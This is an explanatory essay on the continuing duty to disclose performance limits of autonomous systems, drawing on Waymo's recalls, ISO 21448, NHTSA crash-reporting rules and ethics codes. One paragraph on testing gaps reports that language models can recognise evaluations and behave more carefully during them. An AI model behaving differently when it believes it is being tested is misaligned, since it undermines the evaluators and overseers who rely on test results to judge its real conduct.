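# Disclosing the performance limits of deployed autonomous systems

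## What performance limits are and why testing misses some of them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task in a changing environment without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, some medical software and AI agents (programs that operate other software on someone's behalf). Developers test these systems before release, but the systems still meet conditions in use that the tests didn't cover. The company that built or runs the system usually finds out first, because it holds the logs. Disclosure of performance limits concerns what that company should then tell everyone else.

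A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 is a simple example. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this procedure had worked in smaller outages. This outage affected nearly a third of the city. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests piled up, and some cars added to the traffic jam while they waited for an answer. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company manages each car as though it were alone on the road.

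Waymo ran several checks before it began driverless rides in the city. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of them, which tested how the car responds when another road user does something surprising. That kind of test does not load the confirmation service with requests from a whole city.

### Limits, faults, misuse and incidents

A performance limit is a condition or class of conditions in which a system does its task worse than the people relying on it or exposed to it would expect. A delivery robot that cannot climb stairs therefore has no performance limit in this sense if everyone around it knows that it stays on the pavement.

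ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that depend on sensing their surroundings, defines a closely related concept (ISO, 2022). A "performance insufficiency" is a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a "triggering condition" activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The poor recognition is the insufficiency, and whatever circumstance led to the mistake is the trigger. The standard also covers cases where the designers left something out of the specification, such as an uncommon road sign.

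A performance limit does not have to create a danger of injury. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot work out what to do has lowered its own risk of a crash, but it may be blocking a fire engine. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services counted at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody could definitively show that any of these cases had harmed a person. The paper argues that existing safety terminology was mostly written to address other kinds of loss.

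A broken part is a different matter. A cracked lens affects one car, and a mechanic can replace it. Carmakers deal with such faults under a separate standard, ISO 26262. A performance limit remains when every part works: as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out, a perception module may fail to identify objects under specific conditions with no hardware fault at all. Since the weakness sits in the design, every copy has it. When Waymo filed a recall over flooded roads in May 2026, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it estimated that 100 per cent of the 3,791 vehicles concerned had the defect. (NHTSA is the US regulator for vehicle safety. A recall of software is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and no car need go back to a garage.)

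ISO defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. Examples include switching on a highway function in a city street, where the car then drives through a stop sign, and falling asleep while using a hands-free assistant that needs supervision. Misuse is not always easy to separate from a performance limit. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system, and its standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a camera meant to detect dozing drivers misses one, that is itself a performance limit. It is also hard to blame a driver for trusting the car in conditions that the developer knew it handled badly but did not disclose.

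Several incidents may share a single performance limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains how it identified one such limit. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the filing describes a single defect: the car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed because it gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fails to recognise the zone, or both.

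A limit disclosure states the conditions in which a system performs badly, how badly it performs, and what to do about it. An incident report, which is what regulators are usually sent, describes each event separately. Naming the limit did not resolve Waymo's problem with closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company issued a new recall, apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, without a final fix.

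### The operating domain and the four areas of ISO 21448

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as places, speeds, weather and tasks. In driving, it is called the "operational design domain". Waymo's ride-hailing domain in 2022 excluded freeways and parking lots in dense urban areas. A weakness outside the domain does little damage as long as the system stays inside, so it matters who keeps it there. Koopman and Widen observe that this job traditionally fell to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. Without one, the system itself must by default refuse a trip it cannot handle, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change during a trip.

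The flood recall shows how that can go wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and still drove into it. The same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Such a change is a different kind of remedy from removing the limit itself. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and held up traffic until the company paused service. The recall had concerned higher-speed roads. A rule that excludes floods also depends on how well the operator knows where the water is.

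ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet by whether the developer knows of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: the developer has examined the scenario and the system copes | Area 4: the system would cope, though nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2: the developer knows that the system behaves hazardously | Area 3: the system would behave hazardously and nobody has found out |

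The developer's task is to shrink the two unsafe areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it from area 2 to area 1. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that the developer must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but for unknown ones must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. They also caution that the size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be. One unsafe scenario that the fleet meets every evening may therefore matter more than a thousand that it meets once a decade.

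Nobody can measure area 3 directly. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), which takes its acronym from the standard's title, "safety of the intended functionality", notes that ISO lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how large the hazardous set is. ISO does require the developer to define, before release, a process for monitoring the system in the field. Koopman and Widen object that the standard nonetheless presumes that a developer can write complete enough specifications before deployment. The monitoring requirement only partly answers their objection, since the developer still has to decide whether to release the system before field monitoring begins.

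For disclosure, it matters that the table reflects what the developer knows, because the same scenario can fall in a different area for someone else. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April, and from then on freeway construction zones were in area 2 for the company. They were still in area 3 for a road worker who had heard nothing in the eight weeks before the recall report reached the regulator on 17 June.

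### Why controlled testing leaves limits undiscovered

Controlled testing covers simulation, closed-course trials, benchmarks and any other test whose conditions the tester chooses. The first difficulty is that there are too many possible conditions to test. If ten features of a scene, such as the rain, the light and the position of the nearest cyclist, can each take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and a simulator running one per second would need more than three hundred years. Testing the features one at a time would miss hazards that arise from their interactions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an obstacle that creates a hazard only if other obstacles stand in particular places.

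Test driving on real roads before release can miss rare conditions. Suppose a condition occurs on average once in ten million miles. A developer that drives one million test miles has about a 90 per cent chance of never encountering it. A fleet that then drives a hundred million miles will encounter it about ten times. A system's exposure to a condition is how often it encounters that condition, and for rare conditions nearly all exposure comes after release. Most field data, the records of how the system behaves in real use, also come after release.

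Test conditions also differ from real ones in ways nobody chose. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) lists lighting, sensor placement and maintenance among the differences that expose weaknesses in live operation, and gives the example of a model trained on high-resolution simulated images that will fail with an 800 by 600 pixel camera. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Some of its 20 requirements seemed to be met in simulation until the engineers tried a physical testbed and ran into the limits of the hardware. The differences can be very small. In *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, Héder (2020) imagines two driverless cars that differ only in colour. The pale grey car has more accidents than the bright yellow one because pedestrians don't see it as well, but the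 designers never thought of paint as part of the driving system. Héder also points out that a processor slows down when it gets hot, so the same car may recognise the same scene less well on a warm day.

Average scores hide some limits even when the test data include the conditions that expose them. Hodge and colleagues criticise the usual practice of scoring a model on a fixed dataset for this reason. A system that fails every time in fog can still score 99 per cent if fog appears in one image out of a hundred.

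Testing can also miss how people change their behaviour around a deployed system. Drivers stop watching a car that has driven well for a month, while a test driver under instructions keeps watching. Koopman and Widen cite a US investigation of a driver-assistance system whose cars kept colliding with emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The recall that followed addressed a pattern rather than a single reproducible fault in the car's behaviour. The system worked outside its proper domain and did too little to keep drivers attentive, and a test of the software alone would have missed the problem with driver attention. Police and road crews also improvise. In Rivers's account, one of the events behind Waymo's November recall began when officers slowed traffic with a rolling roadblock and the car tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder.

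Software updates create a further gap because a test result describes the version the developer tested. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its fleet information about regional outages so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This probably fixes the backlog, but it also makes the cars' record in earlier outages, when checks were more frequent, weaker evidence of how they will behave in the next one. Outsiders who cannot see the change cannot tell whether an old warning still applies.

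The last reason applies mainly to AI models that can tell they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, ran software that engineers had deliberately written to recognise an emissions test and clean up the exhaust only while it lasted. A large language model can distinguish a test from real work without anyone intending it to, from cues such as an artificial-looking task or a company that does not exist. Developers have reported finding remarks in models' written reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. If the model then behaves more carefully, the results describe only how it behaves when it detects a test. This reason is worse than the others because more tests of the same kind will not show how the model behaves in real work.

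Héder thinks the problem is inherent in design, since designers can foresee only some of the circumstances that can occur. That seems right, but it is a poor excuse in any particular case. In 2024, the year before the San Francisco blackout, Koopman and Widen discussed robotaxis that got stranded when a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and asked what would happen if an earthquake or some other common failure cut the power to traffic signals.

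### From the release document to continuing disclosure

Developers have long described limits in documents that they issue once, at release, such as a manual, a safety report or, for machine learning, a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model, giving its intended uses and its measured performance broken down by condition or group. One of their examples reported a smile detector's error rates by age and gender. Model cards improved on reporting a single accuracy figure, and AI companies' much longer system cards descend from them. But a card describes only what the developer had measured by the day of issue, and the format doesn't require the developer to revise it later, though they can.

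Continuing disclosure would use field data to add a limit when use reveals one, correct the estimate of its severity, and withdraw the warning when a remedy has worked. It would cover only material limits, those important enough to change how someone should use, oversee, permit or keep clear of the system. Waymo's post about the blackout provides some of this information. It identifies the condition, the cause and the exposure, more than 7,000 dark signals, but omits how many cars got stuck and how long they waited, so a reader cannot work out how bad the limit was.

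Six parties have a stake in such a statement. The developer designs, trains and updates the system, and the operator runs it. Waymo is both, while a hospital that buys diagnostic software is only an operator. The user relies on the system. A bystander, such as a road worker, is exposed to it without choosing to be. The regulator can restrict it, and independent researchers try to check the developer's account using whatever data they can get. These parties receive different information. US recall rules provide for notices to vehicle owners and dealers, but Waymo stated in both of its filings from the spring and early summer of 2026 that no such notices were necessary because it owned all the cars.

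## Whether there is a continuing duty to disclose

The law already requires companies to make some disclosures after release, but a company that has met its legal duties may still have an ethical duty to disclose more.

1. An autonomous system in use exposes people to a risk.
2. Those people can protect themselves, or consent to the risk, only if they know the conditions in which the system performs badly.
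3. The developer or operator knows those conditions and can tell people about them at modest cost.
4. Anyone who exposes others to a risk, and can cheaply tell them what they need to know about it, owes them that information.
5. The developer's and operator's knowledge grows and changes after release.

The conclusion is that the developer and operator owe disclosure for as long as the system is in use. Only the premise about what people owe each other is moral, and writers on ethics and law have offered several grounds for it. The other premises are factual and hold better for some systems than for others.

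### How far the factual premises hold

The argument doesn't apply to a program that recommends music badly, because such a program puts hardly anyone at risk. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, call a technology "safety-critical" if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whatever its intended purpose. They don't leave the classification to manufacturers, who tend to describe lane-keeping and hands-free driving as convenience features. They also count harm from systems that are working as intended.

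Disclosing a limit helps protect people only if the information reaches someone who can act on it, and that isn't always the person at risk. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis. It works only from recorded numbers, and some of the fluid a patient loses never gets recorded. The program may suggest more fluids when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already has too much. A doctor who knows this can overrule the program at the right moment. A road worker who learns that robotaxis sometimes drive past cones can do much less, though the worker's employer could park a heavy truck across the lane.

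A developer can disclose where a system fails even if it doesn't know why. This matters because, as Burton and colleagues note, the decisions of machine-learning systems are often inscrutable even to their manufacturers. In its recall over freeway construction zones, for example, Waymo named the condition but left open which of two causes was responsible.

A more serious problem is that a company may not know its system's limits because it hasn't looked for them. If the duty covered only what a company already knew, it could escape the duty by leaving its logs unread. Burton and colleagues observe that negligent ignorance is no excuse in moral philosophy, so the premise should cover what the company would know if it monitored the system with reasonable care. That makes the duty more expensive, because monitoring a fleet costs far more than writing a notice, even if a developer that wants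 to improve its product will do much of that monitoring anyway. Companies may worry more about liability and trade secrets, which bear on what they may withhold.

Users learn over time when to trust a system and where it is weak, but an update may also make that knowledge outdated. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when an updated system gives a different output for the same input and users can't tell why. Suppose a radiologist has learned to ignore a program's alarms over one kind of shadow because they are false. If a retrained version gets these shadows right, the habit that used to correct the program's errors now introduces new ones. A developer would therefore have to tell users when an update removes a known limit, even if it never discovered another one.

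### Consent and deployment as an experiment

Medical researchers must tell people about the risks of a trial and get their agreement. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in a 1983 engineering ethics textbook that engineering is also a form of experiment on society, and that informed consent should govern it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) develops this idea, and defines a technology as experimental if there is too little operational experience with it for anyone to readily assess its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense when it came out, whereas a new bridge of a familiar design isn't.

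Millar and Heppner apply the same thinking to robots and AI. They point out that even during the Covid-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine first and test its safety afterwards. Developers of automated driving, however, test on public roads. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in collision detection and emergency braking, and the safety driver was distracted. Millar and Heppner think developers should tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and offer them a real chance to opt out. They add that the usual software licence agreement would not meet this standard.

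A passenger can opt out by taking the bus, but van de Poel gives several reasons why consent is difficult to apply to bystanders. The developer often can't identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if it could ask them all, each person could veto a technology that might benefit everyone else. And with a new technology, the information a rational person would want before agreeing may not exist yet. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, likewise accept that riders can consent before they get into a driverless car but that nobody can ask every member of the public the car might encounter. Even a fully informed pedestrian could withdraw from the experiment only by staying off the streets.

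Disclosure to bystanders therefore can't rest on individual consent. Goedicke and colleagues look for a substitute in emergency medicine research, where the patient may be unconscious. US rules let a review board approve such research with safeguards that include consulting the community beforehand and publishing enough about the results afterwards. Similarly, a public authority could approve road tests on the public's behalf, but its approval would mean little if the company hadn't told it about the system's limits. Van de Poel also replaces individual consent with approval by democratically legitimate bodies, but separately requires that the people affected be informed.

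A company may thus owe it to bystanders to disclose a system's limits to a regulator that can restrict the system and to a public that can criticise the regulator. A state can sensibly bar robotaxis from its freeways, as California did with Waymo, only if it knows how they behave there. When approval is collective, a majority may accept a risk that falls on a few, so Van de Poel adds conditions on protecting vulnerable people, sharing hazards and benefits fairly, and compensating for harm that can't be reversed.

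The comparison with experiments only partly supports a *continuing* duty, because it applies less as experience accumulates. Van de Poel considers nuclear power no longer experimental in some respects after fifty years of operation, though that is very little experience of storing waste for ten thousand years. A robotaxi service that has driven a hundred million miles is hardly an experiment on a dry city street at noon, but it becomes at least partly experimental again when the company rewrites the software or expands to a snowy city. The comparison therefore supports a strong duty at launch and after major changes, but the duty needs another basis in between.

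### Unequal knowledge and control

Few people object that an airline knows far more about its aircraft than its passengers do. Such a gap becomes objectionable when a company depends on the less informed person to keep the system safe. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) examines the "human in the loop", someone who takes part in a system's decisions as they happen, often as a supervisor. These people usually don't know the range of decisions the system can make or the ways it can malfunction. Yet when the system injures someone, their presence can shield its creators from liability. Tschider also describes contracts that make consumers supervise AI they do not and cannot understand.

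Driver assistance is a practical example. Tesla labels many of its automated driving functions "beta" in its manual, the software industry's word for a version that still needs testing by a large group of users. Millar and Heppner cite evidence that drivers have had no formal training in operating these functions, and research suggesting that inattention can rise by 33 per cent when drivers use automation, with lapses of 45 seconds or more. A developer with data from thousands of cars could detect such a change, which drivers would find hard to notice in themselves.

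A company that gives people the job of catching a system's mistakes should keep telling them which mistakes to expect for as long as they have that job. This is a good reason to disclose the system's limits to drivers, doctors and remote operators, but a weaker reason to disclose them to robotaxi passengers, who aren't asked to supervise anything.

### Honesty and earlier claims

Suppose a company announces at launch that its delivery robots stop for pushchairs, which is what its tests showed. A year later it finds that they often fail to detect dark pushchairs at dusk. The announcement was honest when the company made it, but parents may still be relying on it. If the company doesn't correct it, the company is misleading them from the day it found the problem.

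Honesty in this sense includes a duty to correct, which lasts as long as anyone relies on the original claim. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a professional society, asks members in its code of ethics to tell the right people everything relevant about a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems. It also expects them to address inaccurate or misleading information about computing, presumably including their own employer's old announcements.

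A company would find it hard to avoid the duty by claiming nothing, since putting a driverless taxi on the streets already implies that it can cope with ordinary traffic. A company can also mislead the public about what to expect without saying anything false, for example by publishing a favourable average every quarter and never mentioning the conditions in which its system does badly.

### Prevention of harm

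There is reason to tell someone about a limit if doing so would prevent an injury, even if they haven't consented to anything or heard any claims. The person who can prevent the injury may be a competitor. Goedicke and colleagues argue that a dangerous road situation is dangerous whichever company's car meets it, so a company that keeps quiet makes its rivals' tests more dangerous than they need to be. They draw a comparison with the US system for medical devices, in which manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency publishes the reports, so other manufacturers can learn from them.

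Goedicke and colleagues also make a fairness argument. The public bears the risk of road testing, while the company gains most of the knowledge. Publishing safety data returns part of that benefit to the public. The fairness argument is probably weaker for a mature service that already makes the roads safer, but the preventive argument doesn't depend on the stage of development.

Disclosing a problem is no substitute for fixing it. *Ethical Implications* (2019), which applies a code for software engineers to Tesla's Autopilot, criticises the company both for making necessary fixes late and for not immediately acknowledging fault. Correcting one failing would not have corrected the other. If Uber had announced that it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, Elaine Herzberg would have been no safer. Millar and Heppner therefore have a separate principle, borrowed from the medical "standard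 of care", that developers must leave existing safeguards in place during tests.

### Accountability when responsibility is unclear

When a careless human driver runs over a pedestrian, people know whom to blame, but when an autonomous system does it, nobody may deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Burton and colleagues explain it using two conditions that go back to Aristotle: a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had relevant control over it and relevant knowledge of it and its likely consequences. The engineers didn't choose the manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian and may not have foreseen it, and the passenger could do nothing about it.

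Disclosure narrows the gap by establishing who knew what. A developer that has published a limit can't later claim that a resulting accident was unforeseeable. If an operator receives the notice and keeps sending cars into the same conditions, others can hold it responsible for that decision. Burton and colleagues propose a method for the design stage, in which a team tests its judgements about difficult scenarios against wider moral principles and revises both until they are consistent. They acknowledge that the method doesn't address outcomes that result from events after design, and continuing disclosure would help with those.

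Companies may use disclosure to get rid of responsibility. A developer could send drivers a list of two hundred conditions and blame them for whatever happens next. Tschider's account of people serving as liability shields suggests that this worry is realistic. But responsibility requires control as well as knowledge, so a notice can shift it to a taxi operator that can keep its cars off flooded roads, but not to a cyclist riding past.

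### What professional codes and standards require

ACM's code comes closest among the professional codes to imposing a continuing duty to disclose. Members must report signs of risk that might result in harm, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their organisation's leaders do not act, though ACM cautions that careless reporting can itself do harm. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess them frequently "as the system evolves in use, or it should not be deployed". They must also report to the appropriate parties anything that might result in major risk.

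Older codes are less specific about time, but they do not limit these duties to the period before release. ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* requires engineers to disclose "any actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe to be associated with software. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, commits its members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", in the 2017 wording that NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics* (2019) reproduces. An older version of IEEE's *Code of Ethics*, on one of the institute's regional sites, also commits them to being "honest and realistic" in their claims.

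However, the codes govern individuals. ACM can take action against a member but not against a carmaker. An engineer who finds a limit in the logs can tell a manager, but usually has no right to publish the fleet's data. ACM's code protects confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, and even then the engineer may disclose it only to appropriate authorities. The codes show that the professions recognise a duty to warn, but a company's duty has to be justified on the grounds already described.

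IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is aimed more directly at those who build and run autonomous systems. One of its principles, as listed by the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), is that creators and operators "shall provide evidence of the effectiveness and fitness" of their systems. This evidence ought to include where a system is unfit, although the principle doesn't state this explicitly. The document presents its authors' vision and not necessarily IEEE policy.

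Winfield, Booth and colleagues' *IEEE P7001* (2021) describes the draft of IEEE 7001, a technical standard for transparency, and the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* announced the published version. The draft rates a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person receiving it. Explaining why a robot did something is a different task from listing the conditions in which it performs badly. For bystanders, the lowest level requires only that the system identifies itself and that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it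 collects. A robotaxi could meet the lowest level even if its maker did not disclose that it performs badly in construction zones. Burton and colleagues report the more direct view of a German government ethics commission that the public should be made aware of the performance limits of highly automated vehicles.

### The objection that the system is safer than people

Suppose a driverless taxi injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Its developer might argue that it has no duty to disclose the taxi's weaknesses, because each trip the taxi takes over from a human driver makes the roads safer, and a frightening notice may send passengers back to more dangerous cars. The developer might add that nobody asks human drivers to publish a list of the conditions in which they drive badly.

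A good average may well justify allowing the system on the road, but people can't learn from it how to behave around the system once it is there. Regulators approve medicines that do far more good than harm, and manufacturers still list the side effects, including ones Millar and Heppner describe as very minor, such as dry mouth and itchy skin. A patient who reads the leaflet can benefit from the medicine and avoid some of the harm.

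An average can also conceal a transfer of risk from one group to another. Imagine a city where human drivers injure 100 people a year, ten of them road workers. Driverless cars replace the human drivers and injure 50 people a year, 30 of them road workers. Total injuries have halved, but road workers are three times as likely to be hurt. They have a strong claim to be told this, and the lower total would do little to answer it. Van de Poel's condition that hazards and benefits be fairly distributed applies here, and nobody can check whether a company meets it without knowing where the system performs badly.

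A system's average safety record is hard to interpret without results broken down by condition, because it depends on where and when the system drove. If a company built its record on city streets and then expands onto freeways, the old average is of little use for estimating the new risk. Outsiders need the breakdown to judge whether "safer than people" will still be true next year.

Everyone knows roughly how human drivers fail. They get tired, drink and look at their phones, and other road users have learned to watch for the signs. A driverless car may fail where a person would have no difficulty, and thousands of cars may share the same limit. The comparison with human drivers also doesn't entirely support the objector, since drivers in Britain who develop epilepsy must tell the licensing agency.

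The worry about frightening passengers is more serious. If a notice led many people to switch to more dangerous cars, preventing harm would be a reason not to issue it in that form. The company could state the limit alongside the overall safety comparison, which would be more honest than giving either alone. But the worry applies only to passengers choosing how to travel, so it gives no reason to keep the limit from regulators or highway departments.

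### The objection that the duty has no bounds

A large fleet produces new findings every day, software updates keep changing its behaviour, and some systems stay in use for decades. No one could fulfil a duty to disclose everything for ever, so one might conclude that there is no continuing duty.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure. The developer would track many aspects of the system's behaviour and tell a given group of users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system or oversee it. A slight shift in overall accuracy might stay in the developer's records, while a doubling of missed fractures in children would be reported to the radiologists. Reporting every change would overload users with information of little value, which a doctor in acute care has no time to read. Reporting nothing would leave users relying on a system that had changed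 without their knowledge. Freezing the software wouldn't solve the problem either, because the system would fit the world less well as conditions changed.

A company must disclose only the limits that meet the threshold, and it need only take reasonable care to find them. How much care is reasonable should depend on the danger and the company's means. The maker of a small lawn-mowing robot doesn't need to monitor its product as closely as the operator of a national fleet of autonomous taxis, but if it hears of three injured hedgehogs, it should probably ask its customers how they use the robot at night. The duty also ends when exposure to the danger ends.

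A duty can last a long time without being large. Someone who keeps a dog that bites should warn visitors for as long as they keep the dog, which may be fifteen years, but that does not make the obligation unlimited.

### Dividing the duty between developer and operator

A company that both designs and runs a system, as Waymo does, owes the whole duty. Where the roles are separate, each side may be tempted to leave disclosure to the other. One practitioner interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) said that whether a system would still work in ten years was "not under our control", and that developers shouldn't really care about it. This attitude has some basis, since another interviewee had built a system around criteria agreed with a client, who then ignored its recommendations and decided by other criteria.

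A developer that no longer controls how a client uses its system is less responsible for that use, but it still knows the system's design. It is sensible to divide the duty to disclose according to what each side knows and controls. The developer should disclose limits that every copy shares, and say when an update has added or removed one. The operator should disclose how the system performs at its site, warn the people there and report new failures to the developer. Ferrario and Hatherley note that two copies of what seems to be the same system can behave differently at two sites because of local data or update schedules, so some limits will be visible only to the operator.

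Suppose a hospital notices its sepsis program giving poor advice on a few patients with kidney disease. The hospital can warn its own doctors, but it can't tell whether the cause is chance or a flaw in the program. The developer may be able to tell if forty hospitals send it their reports. Because each side needs the other's information, their contract should require them to share it. According to Packt Hub's summary of *Ethically Aligned Design*, creators should specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators should meet those requirements. Creators should also tell the people affected what the operator's role is and what operator error could lead to.

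Job titles don't reliably show who has control. A drone specialist interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* said that rules require a remote human pilot to manage the flight, but for technical reasons the pilot isn't always in full control. A developer that knew when control tended to drop out could not leave the matter to the pilot. Van de Poel requires that responsibilities for monitoring, adapting and stopping an experiment be clearly distributed, because new technology often has no single experimenter. If the developer knows that the operator has failed to pass on a serious warning, it should go directly to the regulator or the public. Otherwise the people at risk would lose their protection because of a contract they weren't party to.

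When a developer plans to end support for a system, ACM's code requires that users be told the risks of continued use "long before support ends", and that the developer help them move to an alternative. A final notice should list the limits known at that date and state that nobody will be looking for new ones. New limits will still appear. For example, a delivery robot trained to recognise road signs in 2026 will get worse at its job as towns replace the signs, even if its code doesn't change.

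After that date the developer no longer receives field data, so it can't reasonably owe the same monitoring as before. It should still pass on what it happens to learn, such as a dangerous flaw it finds in a newer product that shares the old one's software. Most of the duty then falls on the operator, who still chooses each day to run the system. An operator that can't monitor the system or pay someone else to do so should retire it. That seems to follow from ACM's rule that a system with unpredictable risks needs frequent reassessment or should not be in use. A bankrupt developer can't answer questions, so regulators and operators have good reason to obtain a developer's records of known limits while it is still in business.

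## What the law already requires

No single law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires companies to disclose the performance limits of autonomous systems in general. Parts of that duty appear in vehicle safety law, state permits, medical device regulation, AI statutes and product liability. These rules differ most in what triggers them. Some apply after a crash, some apply once a company decides its product has a defect, and a few apply even if nothing has gone wrong.

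### Crash reports to NHTSA

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA doesn't approve a driverless car before it goes on the road and has to look for defects afterwards. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, makes named manufacturers and operators report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

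A crash counts if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious automated-driving crashes are due by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage count only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

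The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. A newspaper story or a lawsuit counts as notice, and the company must report even allegations it hasn't verified. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Until 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) that this forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, even though its own follow-up often began several days later. The agency also expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year, most of which take an analyst about 15 minutes to review. These reports will reveal a performance limit only if someone notices that several of them share a condition.

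The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. This includes an impact between two other vehicles if the automated car contributed, for example by braking suddenly. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine or drives through a closed lane without a collision has not crashed under this definition. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents that Rivers counts between 1 October and 9 November 2026 involved a collision, so none would have required a crash report.

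Several commenters asked NHTSA to widen the order in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, fleet mileage or a more detailed classification of the operating domain. It said the order was an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies, and that the agency could request mileage when it investigated. NHTSA kept the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve the collection of reports for another three years. The order itself runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

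NHTSA publishes a data file, updated monthly, that lists the company, the vehicle model, the month of the crash, the road conditions and a written account. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and any part of the written account. Those three would be the most useful for identifying a performance limit. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, also cautions that the counts aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, so a company with more crashes than a rival may have fewer crashes per mile.

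### Recall reports and letters to owners

The federal recall rules come closer to requiring disclosure of performance limits. Under 49 CFR Part 573, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (NHTSA, 2020), a manufacturer must send NHTSA a report within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. The report describes the defect and its risk, how many vehicles may have the defect, what percentage probably do, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. The manufacturer must also correct some of these details within five working days of getting new information. NHTSA posts the reports online, which is why the public knows so much about Waymo's problems with floods and construction zones.

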